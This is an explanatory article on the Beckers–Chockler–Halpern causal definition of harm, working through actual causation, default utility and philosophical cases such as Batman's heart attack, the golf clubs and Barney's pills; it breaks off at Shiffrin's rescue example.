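# The Beckers–Chockler–Halpern definition of harm: actual causation, default utility and degrees of harm

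## Background: causal models and the problem of defining harm

The Beckers–Chockler–Halpern definition of harm is a formal test of whether an event harmed someone. Later versions also measure how much harm it did. Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, who had previously studied causality, built the definition on causal models, which are mathematical descriptions of what depends on what. Roughly, an event harms a person if it causes an outcome that is worse for that person than both a default level of well-being and the alternative outcome it is compared with.

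Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, gave the yes-or-no definition. The journal *Minds and Machines* published an expanded version under the same title, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024), *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. They presented a second paper, on amounts of harm, at the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI in 2023. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, a preprint under review, give the extended text of that paper. A note in the preprint's current version dates Halpern's death to 13 February 2026. The order of the two papers follows their view that it makes sense to ask how much harm there was only after establishing that there was some.

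Beckers, Chockler and Halpern write in a footnote to their NeurIPS paper that a talk by Jonathan Richens drew their attention to harm. The same year the paper came out, Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson published a rival definition that compares what someone did with a default action.

### Why a formal definition

People mostly manage without a definition of harm, but Beckers and colleagues argue that automated systems need one because they have no informal understanding of it. In one of their examples, a hospital system that reads brain scans more accurately overall than humans do misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what a human reader would have achieved. The hospital may grant that a human reader would probably have saved this patient, but reply that using the system is the best policy, so the fair comparison is with outcomes possible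 under that policy. The two sides can therefore disagree about whether the system harmed the patient even if they agree on every fact.

The other motive was legal. Beckers and colleagues counted over 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act (*Quantifying Harm* gives over 29) and noted that, by the Commission's own account, stakeholders wanted the word defined. The legislators did not define it. Recital 5 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) says that harm may be material or immaterial, and mentions physical, psychological, societal and economic harm, but gives no test for when harm has occurred.

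The EU AI Act's *Article 3* now has 70 numbered definitions, but none of them defines harm. It defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and its definition of "serious incident" covers a malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" serious harm to someone's health. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the act in July 2026, did not add a definition of harm. Courts often work with undefined words, so the omission does not prove that the law needs a formula. But anyone who wants to calculate risk as the act defines it needs some way to tell whether harm has occurred and how severe it is.

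### The counterfactual account and Bradley's challenge

Philosophers discuss the counterfactual comparative account of harm more than any other. On this account, an event harms you if you would have been better off without it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, formulates it as a comparison between how well off the person is as a result of the event and how well off they are in the closest possible world where the event does not occur. The account easily explains why killing someone painlessly normally harms them, since they would otherwise have lived longer.

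Ben Bradley defended the account in the 2000s but gave it up in "Doing Away with Harm" (2012), citing two difficulties as very serious. The first is preemption. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack, yet the heart attack seems to have harmed him. The second is distinguishing harm from a mere failure to benefit. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had given them away, but Batman does not seem to have harmed him. The account yields too little harm in the first case and too much in the second, so simply making it stricter or looser will not help.

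Bradley thought the rival accounts were no better. He concluded that the notion of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that ethicists should replace it with better-behaved notions.

The concept of harm would be hard to give up. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg point out that some moral principles explicitly refer to harm, such as the doctrine that distinguishes doing harm from allowing it, and that people who reject those principles can still think an action's harmfulness is a reason against it. They propose that to harm someone is to affect that person's well-being adversely, but they don't analyze "affect adversely" and instead rely on readers' understanding of the phrase. Their account may well be correct, but without such an analysis a programmer can't use it to compute whether an action is harmful.

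### Causal accounts and Bontly's contrasts

Another family of accounts starts from causation, since we speak of *causing* harm. Erik Carlson, Johansson and Risberg surveyed these accounts in 2021. According to all of them, an event harms a person if it causes a state of affairs that is a harm for that person. They differ about what makes the state a harm.

On the causal-intrinsic-badness account, an event harms someone only if it causes a state that is bad in itself for them. Being dead is arguably not bad in itself, so the account implies that painless killing is harmless. A temporal version instead requires that the event leave the person worse off than before. Johansson and Risberg give the counterexample of Bamm-Bamm, a boy on his way to full recovery from a long illness, whose mother drugs him so that some symptoms become chronic. She has plainly harmed him, even though he ends up exactly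 as well off as he was before.

The causal-counterfactual account does better. It counts the state as a harm if the person would have been better off without it. But suppose that Batman owns two sets of golf clubs, one very good and one superb, and gives Robin the very good set when he would otherwise have given him the superb one. Robin would have been better off without the state of owning merely very good clubs, so the account counts a generous present as a harm.

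Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, and Thomas Bontly, in 2016, brought contrasts into the account. Bontly's version is the one that Beckers, Chockler and Halpern formalise. An event *e* harms a person if one can find a contrast event *e′*, a state *s* and a contrast state *s′* such that:

- *e* rather than *e′* causes *s* rather than *s′*; and
- the person is worse off in *s* than in *s′*.

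Bontly devised this account for the non-identity problem, Derek Parfit's puzzle about policies that seem to wrong future people who would never have existed under any other policy. Carlson and Johansson (2019) argue in *Bontly on Harm and the Non-Identity Problem* that it does not achieve what Bontly wanted. In one example, Mike lives two centuries after his community chose a risky energy policy, and he dies in the resulting catastrophe. The policy caused the catastrophe rather than its absence, and Mike would have been better off without the catastrophe, so the policy harmed him. By the same reasoning, the policy benefited Mike by causing him to own a sailboat rather than not, since he would have been worse off without the sailboat. If we count everything good in his life this way, the policy benefits him overall.

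Johansson and Risberg have a shorter objection, in which the superb set contains two clubs and the very good set contains one. Giving Robin the very good set rather than nothing causes him to own an odd number of clubs rather than an even number. But if he had owned an even number, he would have had the two superb clubs. So he is worse off, and the present again counts as a harm.

The trick is to change the alternative halfway through. "An even number" means no clubs in the causal condition, but two superb ones in the comparison of well-being. Bontly's wording allows this switch. In the formal version, states of affairs become values of a single outcome variable, and a causal model determines which outcome goes with which alternative event. This rules out the switch. Mike's case remains difficult because a model of it would need a number for how good it is for Mike never to exist, and the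 definition does not include one.

### Causal models

The causal models that the authors use go back to work by Halpern and Judea Pearl. Beckers and colleagues mention in passing a person who promises to water a neighbour's plants and fails to do so, and three variables are enough for a first model of the case:

- *M* is 1 if the person remembers the plants and 0 if not.
- *W* is 1 if the person waters them and 0 if not.
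- *O* is 1 if the plants live and 0 if they die.

*M* is exogenous, which means that factors outside the model determine its value. *W* and *O* are endogenous, so each has a structural equation that gives its value in terms of other variables. The equations are *W* = *M* (the person waters the plants if and only if they remember) and *O* = *W* (the plants live if and only if they are watered).

A context is a choice of values for the background variables. In the context *M* = 0, the first equation gives *W* = 0 and the second gives *O* = 0, which means that the person forgets and the plants die.

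We work out what would have happened otherwise by intervening on a variable. Setting *W* to 1 means replacing the equation *W* = *M* with *W* = 1 and leaving everything else alone. The other equation now gives *O* = 1. *M* is still 0, because an intervention doesn't change anything that comes before the variable. This result is written [*W* ← 1](*O* = 1), which means that if *W* were set to 1, *O* would be 1. The equations give the answer, so nobody has to decide which possible world is closest.

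An event *X* = *x* is a but-for cause of an outcome *O* = *o* in a context if both occur there and setting *X* to some other value *x′* would have produced a different outcome. Not watering the plants (*W* = 0) is therefore a but-for cause of their death. An omission can be a cause because the model represents it as a value of a variable, like any other event.

Now add rain as a second background variable, *R*, and let the plants live if they get water from either source, so that *O* = 1 when *W* = 1 or *R* = 1. There are four contexts:

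| Context | *W* | *O* | *O* if *W* were switched | Is the actual value of *W* a but-for cause of *O*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets, dry (*M* = 0, *R* = 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Forgets, rain (*M* = 0, *R* = 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Remembers, dry (*M* = 1, *R* = 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Remembers, rain (*M* = 1, *R* = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

The equations are the same in every row, but what counts as a cause varies with the context. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern therefore always define causation, and with it harm, relative to both a model and a context.

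A causal model consists of a set of background (exogenous) variables, a set of endogenous variables, a range of possible values for each variable, and a function for each endogenous variable that returns its value given the values of the others. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern consider only acyclic models, in which no variable depends on itself by way of others. Each setting of the background variables, called a context, therefore has exactly one solution, which can be found by working downwards from those variables. The equations are deterministic, and uncertainty is represented by a probability for each context, for instance a 10% chance that the person forgets and the week is dry.

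Someone still has to choose the variables in a causal model, and two people may choose differently. Beckers and colleagues accept this, but claim that causal models make such choices explicit, so that people can argue about them.

### Utility, and the counterfactual account restated

A utility function *u* assigns a number to every value of *O*, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For the owner of the plants, we might put *u*(*O* = 1) = 1 and *u*(*O* = 0) = 0.6. The 2024 paper keeps utilities between 0 and 1, while *Quantifying Harm* allows any real number. The numbers usually express the preferences of the person who may have been harmed, but Beckers and colleagues allow exceptions. If the question is whether a parent harms a child by refusing it ice cream, for example, they allow the parent's utilities to be used instead.

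They also restate the counterfactual comparative account in these terms. Suppose that *X* = *x* and *O* = *o* in some context. Then *X* = *x* counterfactually harms the person if setting *X* to some alternative *x′* would have given an outcome *o′* with *u*(*o*) < *u*(*o′*). In the dry context, forgetting the plants harms their owner, because 0.6 is less than 1.

The account that philosophers defend is slightly different. Hanna's formulation considers only the closest world without the event, whereas the restatement accepts any alternative in the model. They differ when the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes, would otherwise have sprayed both, and could have left him alone. Under Hanna's formulation this is not harm, since Batman would otherwise have been worse off. Under the restatement it is harm, because leaving him alone is one of the alternatives, so the restatement already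 avoids one objection to the original.

It still faces Bradley's two difficulties. Suppose that the person never promised anything and was a stranger walking past the dry garden. *M* now represents whether the stranger thinks of watering the plants, but the equations and utilities are unchanged, so the definition still implies that the stranger harmed the owner. The model so far does not distinguish breaking a promise from not doing a favor that nobody owed. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern add a default utility to make this distinction.

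A default utility cannot solve the problem of preemption, which requires a different test for causation. If an intervention removes Batman's heart attack, the cannonball kills him instead. He dies either way, so the heart attack is not a but-for cause of his death.

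## Causing one outcome rather than another

Batman's heart attack seems to have killed him, although he would have died without it. To get this result, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern use a definition of causation from Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), which Halpern restated in a 2016 book. The definition keeps the but-for test but lets us hold some other facts fixed when we apply it.

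### The three conditions

Halpern's version defines when one event causes another. Beckers and colleagues rewrite it so that it also names the alternatives. In a given model and context, the event *X* = *x*, as opposed to the alternative value *x′*, counts as an actual cause of the outcome *O* = *o*, as opposed to the outcome *o′*, if:

- AC1. *X* = *x* and *O* = *o* both actually happen.
- AC2. There is a set *W* of variables, with actual values *w*, such that [*X* ← *x′*, *W* ← *w*](*O* = *o′*), where *o′* differs from *o*.
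- AC3. *X* is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of *X* satisfies AC1 and AC2.

To test AC2, we switch the event to its alternative, and we may also freeze any set *W* of other variables at the values they actually had. AC2 holds if the outcome then changes to *o′*. If *W* is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so any single event that is a but-for cause is also an actual cause. We need AC3 because *X* can stand for several variables at once. Halpern points out that without AC3, if dropping a lit cigarette causes a fire, then so does dropping the cigarette and sneezing.

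The contrasts matter when there are more than two possibilities. In the tear-gas case, the Joker sprayed one of Batman's eyes but could have sprayed none or both. Spraying one eye rather than none causes one sore eye rather than none, and spraying one rather than both causes one sore eye rather than two. But spraying one eye rather than none does not cause one sore eye rather than two, because if we set the number of sprayed eyes to zero, the equations give no sore eyes, not two. This blocks the objection about odd and even numbers of golf clubs.

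AC2 lets us freeze variables only at their actual values. Halpern and Pearl's earlier versions, from 2001 and 2005, also let us give them values they never had, and added a further condition that ruled out some, but not all, of the bad results. Suppose that an accomplice loads a gun for a man who never fires it, and a different gunman shoots a prisoner dead. The 2001 version counts loading the unused gun as a cause of the death, since it would have mattered if its holder had fired and the other gunman had not. The 2005 version fixes this case but gets some elections wrong. If a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2, adding a third candidate who gets no votes makes the two people who voted for the loser causes of the victory.

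Neither result follows from the 2015 version, because we can no longer suppose that the unused gun went off or that people voted differently. The 2015 version is also strictly more demanding than the two older ones. Halpern proves that anything that is part of a cause under it is a cause under both of them.

### Batman's heart attack

Beckers and colleagues model Bradley's case with five variables, each of which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not:

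- *H*: Batman has a heart attack.
- *C*: the cannonball hits his body.
- *S*: he dies of the heart attack.
- *K*: the cannonball kills him.
- *D*: he dies.

The equations are *S* = *H*, *K* = not-*S* and *C*, and *D* = *S* or *K*. The second equation means that the cannonball kills Batman only if it hits him and the heart attack hasn't already killed him. In the actual context, *H* = 1 and *C* = 1, so *S* = 1, *K* = 0 and *D* = 1.

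| Change to the model | *S* | *K* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (what actually happened) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *H* ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *H* ← 0, *K* ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *C* ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The but-for test fails in the second row because removing the heart attack makes *S* 0, so the cannonball kills Batman and *D* is still 1. In the third row, we remove the heart attack and hold *K* at 0, which makes *D* 0. The cannonball did not kill anyone, so 0 is the actual value of *K* and AC2 permits us to hold it there. AC2 therefore holds with *W* = {*K*}, and AC3 holds trivially because *H* is a single variable. So the heart attack rather than its absence caused Batman to be dead rather than alive.

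The cannonball fails the same test. As long as *S* is 1, Batman is dead whatever value we give *C*, and holding other variables at their actual values does not change that.

In the third row, a flaming cannonball hits a living man and fails to kill him, which is very strange. The second row, not the third, describes what would have happened without the heart attack, and Batman dies there.

The verdict depends on including *K* in the model. If the only variables were *H*, *C* and *D*, with *D* = *H* or *C*, the heart attack would not be a cause, because Batman would still die if we removed it and held *C* at 1. Halpern makes the same point about a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. The model has to include the facts that make us think Suzy broke the bottle, namely that her rock hit it and Billy's did not.

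Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, object that such extra variables seem to hard-code the answer and that nobody has said how many a model needs. I think the first objection is too strong in the Batman example, since a doctor with no theory of causation could establish that his heart stopped before the cannonball arrived.

 Halpern adds that the model can leave it to the context who gets there first. The complaint has more force where nothing comes first.

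### Two shots at once

Suppose Ann and Ben shoot a man at the same instant, and either shot alone would have killed him. Let *A* be 1 if Ann shoots, let *B* be 1 if Ben shoots, and let *D* be 1 if the man dies, so that *D* = *A* or *B*. In the actual context, *A* = 1 and *B* = 1, so *D* = 1.

If we set *A* to 0, Ben's shot still kills the man. Under AC2 we can freeze *B* only at its actual value of 1, which doesn't prevent the death. So AC2 fails for Ann's shot, and likewise for Ben's. If we set both *A* and *B* to 0, the man lives, so AC2 holds for the pair of shots. AC3 holds too, because neither shot satisfies AC2 alone. The pair is therefore a cause of the death, and each shot is only what Halpern calls "part of a cause".

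In *Actual Causality*, a set of survey slides, Halpern discusses the same structure with two arsonists and admits that the result seems inconsistent with how people talk. He suggests that what we ordinarily call a cause may be part of a cause in the technical sense. Alternatively, we can say that the but-for cause of the fire is that at least one arsonist dropped a match. In the 2015 paper he also sees an advantage in the result, since it distinguishes fires for which either match was enough from fires that needed both.

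Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's definition of harm inherits this result because it requires a harmful event to cause the bad outcome. Applied as written, it implies that neither Ann's shot nor Ben's harmed the man, although the pair of shots did. This is hard to accept, especially if the definition is meant to help decide who harmed whom. We could avoid it by reading "cause" as "part of a cause" throughout. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, reports that Halpern recommends this reading in his 2016 book. But reading "cause" this way creates another problem, which the bodyguard example below illustrates.

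In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. The table shows how the verdicts change, in an odd way, with the amount needed to kill the fish.

| Lethal amount | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | Cause | Cause |
| 80 kg | Cause | Not even part of a cause |
| 50 kg | Part of a cause | Part of a cause |

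Company A is a cause on its own if it takes 80 kilograms to kill the fish, but not if it takes 50, because B's 60 kilograms would then have killed them anyway. If it takes 80, B is not a cause at all, although Halpern notes that B would typically be considered a contributing cause in law.

Halpern suggests handling such cases with degrees of responsibility, which he developed with Chockler. Roughly, an event's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the smallest number of variables we must change or freeze to alter the outcome. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, six votes have to change, so each voter has degree 1/6. If the vote is 6 to 5, each voter for the winner has degree 1. By this formula Ann and Ben each have degree 1/2, but so does Batman's heart attack, because we had to change *H* and freeze *K*. The measure therefore does not distinguish one of two simultaneous killers from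 a single killer with a backup.

Adding variables can also turn parts of causes into causes. Halpern shows this with a forest fire, and the same happens with the shooting if the model has separate variables for whether Ann alone killed the man, Ben alone killed him, or both did. If we set *A* to 0 and hold "Ben alone killed him" at its actual value of 0, the man lives. So Ann's shot is now a cause, and so is Ben's. Halpern regards this as a feature, because including these variables suggests that we care about how the death came about.

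But if we add only the variable for Ben alone killing him, Ann's shot is a cause and Ben's is not even part of one. The equations are the same as in Batman's case, with Ann's shot in place of the heart attack and Ben's in place of the cannonball. The asymmetry in Batman's model reflects the order of events, but Ann and Ben shot simultaneously, so the choice of variables alone clears Ben. Halpern defends this verdict too, on the ground that someone who uses such a model is interested in only one of the two causes. That may be fine for an engineer investigating a fire, but if Ann is on trial, whoever chose the model should have to justify leaving out the matching variable for her.

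### Same equations, different intuitions

The definition uses only the equations and the values of the variables, so it must treat two cases alike if these match, but people do not always do so. In an example that Halpern takes from Knobe and Fraser, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. An assistant and Professor Smith each take one, and the receptionist has no pen when she needs to write down an important message. Although both acts are but-for causes of the problem and their roles in the model are symmetrical, most people say that Professor Smith caused it.

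In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern had already concluded that causality must involve more than the equations. To address this, he and Christopher Hitchcock rank possible situations by how normal they are. Whenever AC2 holds, there is a situation that shows it, which they call a witness. The witness for the professor is a situation in which only the assistant takes a pen, and the witness for the assistant is one in which only the professor does. The first is more normal because it follows the rule about pens, so the professor is a better cause. "Normal" can mean statistically frequent, typical, or in line with social or moral norms. Halpern treats the ranking as subjective and as open to argument by lawyers.

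We can also ignore any witness that is not at least as normal as what actually happened. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but an assassin has decided at the last minute not to poison it. The drinker survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote. This is the same structure as Ann and Ben, so the antidote is part of a cause of the survival. If we read "part of a cause" as "cause" in order to hold Ann responsible, we also have to say that the antidote caused the drinker to survive, even though there was no poison.

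The filter can distinguish the two cases. The bodyguard's witness is a situation with poison and no antidote, which Halpern argues is not at least as normal as the actual situation. The witness for Ann and Ben is a situation in which nobody shoots anyone, which is surely more normal than what they did.

In a harder variant, the assassin does poison the coffee, but only because the bodyguard has put in the antidote. If we remove the antidote and hold the poison fixed, the drinker dies, so the antidote is a cause of survival under every version of the definition. Halpern agrees that this seems unreasonable, since the bodyguard only neutralised a threat he had caused. Halpern again uses the filter to exclude the situation in which the assassin adds poison without any antidote, because it contradicts the story.

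Batman's case, however, has the same structure. Once we fix *C* at 1, the cannonball kills Batman exactly when there is no heart attack, just as the coffee is free of poison exactly when there is no antidote. The witness for the heart attack is a situation in which Batman survives a direct hit from a flaming cannonball. If the filter excludes the strange situation in the coffee case, we need a reason why it does not exclude this one too, or we lose the verdict the definition was meant to give.

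Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that cases with the same structure can receive different verdicts, and mention an example about an officer's order to two soldiers. They set the problem aside because it is not specific to harm. Norms enter their definition through the default utility, which applies to outcomes. The professor and the assistant contributed to the same outcome, so a default utility cannot distinguish between them.

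### Other definitions of causation

Halpern says in the 2015 paper that he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition of causation is the right one, and he supports his own mainly with examples. Beckers thinks examples cannot settle which definition is right, because there are too many of them and even more intuitions about them. He starts instead from the old idea that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect. He combines six ways of defining sufficiency with two ways of defining necessity to get twelve definitions of causation. One of them is equivalent to Halpern's 2015 definition, but Beckers prefers another.

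He prefers a definition on which an event is a cause if, perhaps together with other actual events, it guarantees the effect along some route through the model, and replacing it with an alternative would not guarantee the effect along any part of that route. Batman's heart attack is a cause of his death because it guarantees the death by way of *S*, whereas without it the only guarantee of his death runs through *K*, which is not on that route. In the shooting example, Ann's shot is also a cause in its own right, because it guarantees the death directly and her not shooting would not.

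Beckers (2020) makes a related proposal in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*. It combines a requirement that the cause make a difference with the sufficient-set test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed partly because the but-for test worked badly in law.

Beckers has since taken a different approach. *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers 2024) drops the assumption that the equations always have a unique solution, so an equation can allow several values. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers 2025) uses these models to define causation. The definition simplifies a model by deleting an arrow between two variables. The equation for the variable the arrow pointed to must then allow every value it could have given before. An event is a cause if the effect depends on it in some model simplified this way.

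In Batman's case, we can delete the arrow from *K* to *D*. The equation for *D* then gives 1 if *S* = 1, and either 0 or 1 if *S* = 0. Without the heart attack Batman might therefore have lived, so the heart attack is a cause. The cannonball is not a cause, because his death does not depend on it whichever arrows we delete. In the shooting case, we can delete the arrow from Ben's shot to the death. The man might then have lived if Ann had not fired, so her shot is a cause by itself, and by symmetry so is Ben's.

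Beckers justifies the definition by the purpose of causal claims, which he takes to be communicating and learning causal models. But he also checks it against examples, and reports that it agrees with his 2021 definition on all the examples in that paper and corrects it on another. In that other example, Suzy doesn't throw, Billy breaks the bottle, and the model includes a variable for whether Suzy's aim is accurate. The 2021 definition counts Suzy's failure to throw as a cause of the breakage, but the new one does not.

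Researchers also disagree about the nondeterministic models themselves. Barbero (2023), in *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws*, uses nearly identical models with a different account of counterfactuals, and argues that only this account preserves the predictive power of causal statements. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) objects that it is unclear how Beckers's models could represent some features of actions that unfold over time.

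Liu and Belle start from a recorded sequence of actions instead of a set of equations. Roughly, they look for the shortest initial part of the sequence without which the result would not have happened. This avoids arguments over which variables to include, but they concede that it handles preemption badly. If a robot whose goal is to hold at least one object picks up one and then another, their definition counts both actions together as the cause, even though the first had already achieved the goal.

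Beckers's definitions avoid the awkward verdict about Ann and Ben, but they too depend only on the structure of the model, so they imply that the pointless antidote is a cause of survival. Halpern's definition is still in use. In *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) chose it, partly for its conceptual clarity, for an algorithm designed to find every actual cause in a model.

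Beckers and colleagues say that they adopt this definition of causation for definiteness, and that most of their analysis would apply unchanged to other definitions. Someone who is sure that Ann harmed the man could therefore keep the paper's conditions for harm but replace its causal test with one of Beckers's. Both Ann's shot and Ben's would then count as harming him.

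## Harm as an outcome below a default utility

Causing an outcome is not enough to harm someone, whichever causal test we use. The heart attack caused Batman to be dead rather than alive, and by the same test Batman causes Robin to have no golf clubs when he keeps them for himself, but only the first seems to be a harm. Beckers and colleagues separate these cases by adding utilities to the causal model, along with a default utility below which an outcome can count as harm.

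### The causal utility model

A causal utility model is a causal model with three additions:

- an endogenous variable *O* for the outcome;
- a utility function *u*, which gives each value of *O* a number between 0 and 1;
- a default utility *d*, which is also a number between 0 and 1.

Beckers and colleagues write the model as *M* = ((*U*, *V*, *R*), *F*, *u*, *d*). *U* and *V* are the exogenous and endogenous variables, *R* lists their possible values, and *F* contains the structural equations. They note in a footnote that *d* should really be a function from contexts to default utilities, but they use a single number because none of their examples needs more.

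*O* has to cover everything that matters to the person, which may be several things. If a doctor euthanises a patient in great pain, the outcome includes both whether the patient is alive and whether the patient is in pain. Beckers and colleagues combine these facts into one variable. They allow interventions on the whole outcome but not on its parts, because they do not want to consider how one part affects another.

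If life and pain were separate variables, the causal test would let us undo the euthanasia while holding pain at its actual value, "absent", since the dead patient is not in pain. The euthanasia would then count as causing death rather than a comfortable life, even if the doctor had no way to bring that life about. With both facts combined in *O*, undoing the euthanasia gives a patient who is alive and in pain, which is what would really have happened.

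In an appendix to *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Richens, Beard and Thompson ask whether Halpern's causal test still makes a difference under this packaging. If an action affects only the packaged outcome, there is nothing to hold fixed, and the test reduces to the but-for test. But variables can lie between an action and the outcome without being part of it. In Batman's case, *O* only needs to record whether he is alive, so we can still hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him.

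The modeller has to be careful about what the outcome variable *O* records. Suppose that it also records how Batman died. Undoing the heart attack then changes *O* from "dead from a heart attack" to "dead from a cannonball", which is no better for him. We can no longer hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, because that fact is now part of the outcome. The heart attack would therefore not count as harming him, and Bradley's problem of preemption would return.

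### The two conditions

Suppose that *X* = *x* and *O* = *o* are what actually happens in a given model and context. According to Beckers and colleagues, *X* = *x* harms a person if there is an alternative value *x′* such that:

- H1. *u*(*O* = *o*) < *d*; and
- H2. there is an outcome *o′* with a higher utility than *o*, and the fact that *X* is *x* and not *x′* is an actual cause of *O* being *o* and not *o′*.

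An event harms a person if the person ends up below the default (H1) and the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one (H2). H1 is new, while H2 is Bontly's account with Halpern's causal test replacing the undefined word "causes" and utilities replacing "worse off". A further condition, H3, defines the narrower notion of strict harm.

For Batman, we can set *u*(dead) = 0 and *u*(alive) = 1 and take being alive as the default, so *d* = 1. H1 holds because 0 is less than 1. H2 holds because the heart attack passed the causal test earlier. So the heart attack harmed him.

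The better outcome in H2 can also be below the default. If the default *d* is 1, an event that leaves someone with a utility of 0.3 rather than 0.6 can harm them. When the better outcome reaches the default, Beckers and colleagues say that the event causes the person's utility to be lower than the default.

### Golf clubs and tips

H1 distinguishes harming someone from merely failing to benefit them. Let *G* be 1 if Batman gives Robin the clubs and 0 if he keeps them, and let *O* = *G*. Suppose Robin's utility is 0.6 with the clubs and 0.5 without them, and Batman keeps them. His keeping them is a but-for cause of Robin's having no clubs, and Robin would have been better off with them, so H2 holds. On the counterfactual account, this is enough for harm.

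Beckers and colleagues set the default at Robin's utility without clubs, since nothing in the story entitles him to expect any. H1 requires Robin's actual utility to be below the default, but both are 0.5, so H1 fails and Batman has not harmed Robin.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern then change the background. Batman is now a professional golfer, Robin has been his reliable caddy for many years, and Batman has bought him a set of clubs at the start of every season. The default is now plausibly that Robin receives clubs. With *d* = 0.6, H1 holds and Batman has harmed him.

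The tipping example works the same way. Batman considers tipping a waiter but keeps the money. In the United States, waiters depend on tips for much of their income and almost always receive them, so Beckers and colleagues set the default at receiving a tip. In European countries where waiters do not expect tips, they set it at not receiving one. With the numbers from the golf clubs example, the results for the four cases are as follows.

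| Case | Actual utility | *d* | H1 | H2 | Harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin has no claim to clubs | 0.5 | 0.5 | Fails | Holds | No |
| Robin is a caddy who gets clubs every season | 0.5 | 0.6 | Holds | Holds | Yes |
| No tip in the United States | 0.5 | 0.6 | Holds | Holds | Yes |
| No tip where waiters do not expect one | 0.5 | 0.5 | Fails | Holds | No |

The equations and utilities are the same in every row, so only the default can account for the difference. The default can also explain why only one of the two people who failed to water the plants harmed the owner. If a neighbour promised to water them and forgot, we can set the default at living plants, which means the neighbour harmed the owner. For a stranger who only walked past the dry garden, we can set the default at dead plants, and then the stranger harmed nobody.

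### Barney's pills

Beckers and colleagues argue that a definition of harm needs contrasts even when it includes a default, because an event can cause an outcome below the default without harming anyone. This can happen when the default is out of reach. Some diseases, for example, have no permanent cure, and surgery can at best give temporary relief. The default for the patient, as for everyone, is to be alive and healthy. A successful operation causes an outcome below that level, but it does not harm the patient, who would have been worse off without it.

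The same problem arises even when the default is achievable. In a case from Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, Barney has a painful disease and can take pill A on Monday and pill B on Tuesday. He believes that pill A alone will cure him completely and that both together will cure him only partially, so he takes A and skips B. In fact, A alone cures him only partially, and both together would have cured him completely. Without A, nothing he did later would have helped.

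Let *O* be 2 for a complete cure, 1 for a partial cure and 0 for none. Then *O* = 2 if *A* = 1 and *B* = 1, *O* = 1 if *A* = 1 and *B* = 0, and *O* = 0 otherwise. Barney would consider pill B only if he had not taken pill A, so *B* = not-*A*. In the actual context, *A* = 1, *B* = 0 and *O* = 1. We can set the utilities of a complete cure, a partial cure and no cure at 1, 0.5 and 0, and use a complete cure as the default, so *d* = 1. Barney's outcome has a utility of 0.5, which is below the default, so H1 holds for anything he did.

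| Event we are testing | Change to the model | Resulting *O* | Better than *O* = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking pill A | *A* ← 0 (so *B* = 1) | 0 | No |
| Taking pill A | *A* ← 0, *B* ← 0 | 0 | No |
| Not taking pill B | *B* ← 1 (*A* stays at 1) | 2 | Yes |

Taking pill A caused the partial cure, which is below the default, so the version without contrasts would count taking it as harmful. H2 does not, because there is no better outcome to compare with. Without pill A, Barney would not have been cured at all, whether or not we hold *B* at its actual value.

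Carlson and colleagues agree that pill A was harmless, but they present the case as a problem for causal accounts, including Bontly's. They reason that if Barney had not been partially cured, he would have been completely cured, because the closest world to one in which he takes a single pill is one in which he takes both. In their 2022 paper, Beckers and colleagues reply that their definition does not depend on which alternative outcome is closest. In the 2024 version, they also trace several of Carlson and colleagues' other counterexamples to the same reliance on closeness. In Barney's case, the equations determine what happens if he does not take pill A, and a complete cure is not a possible outcome.

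Beckers and colleagues apply the definition only to pill A, but the last row of the table applies it to pill B. Setting *B* to 1 does not affect *A*, because Barney has already taken pill A by Tuesday. If he had taken pill B as well, he would therefore have been completely cured. H1 and H2 both hold, so Barney harmed himself by not taking pill B.

This verdict seems right, as long as we do not read it as a criticism of Barney, who acted sensibly on bad information. But it depends on setting the default at a complete cure. If we set the default at a partial cure, perhaps because most patients with the disease recover no further, then H1 is not met and Barney merely failed to benefit himself. Pill A is harmless wherever we set the default.

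### The rescue that breaks an arm

In a case from Seana Shiffrin, Betty is drowning in a fast-moving river. Veronica grabs her arm and pulls her out, accidentally breaking the arm. Shiffrin holds that the rescue harmed Betty, because Veronica could have pulled her out without breaking it.

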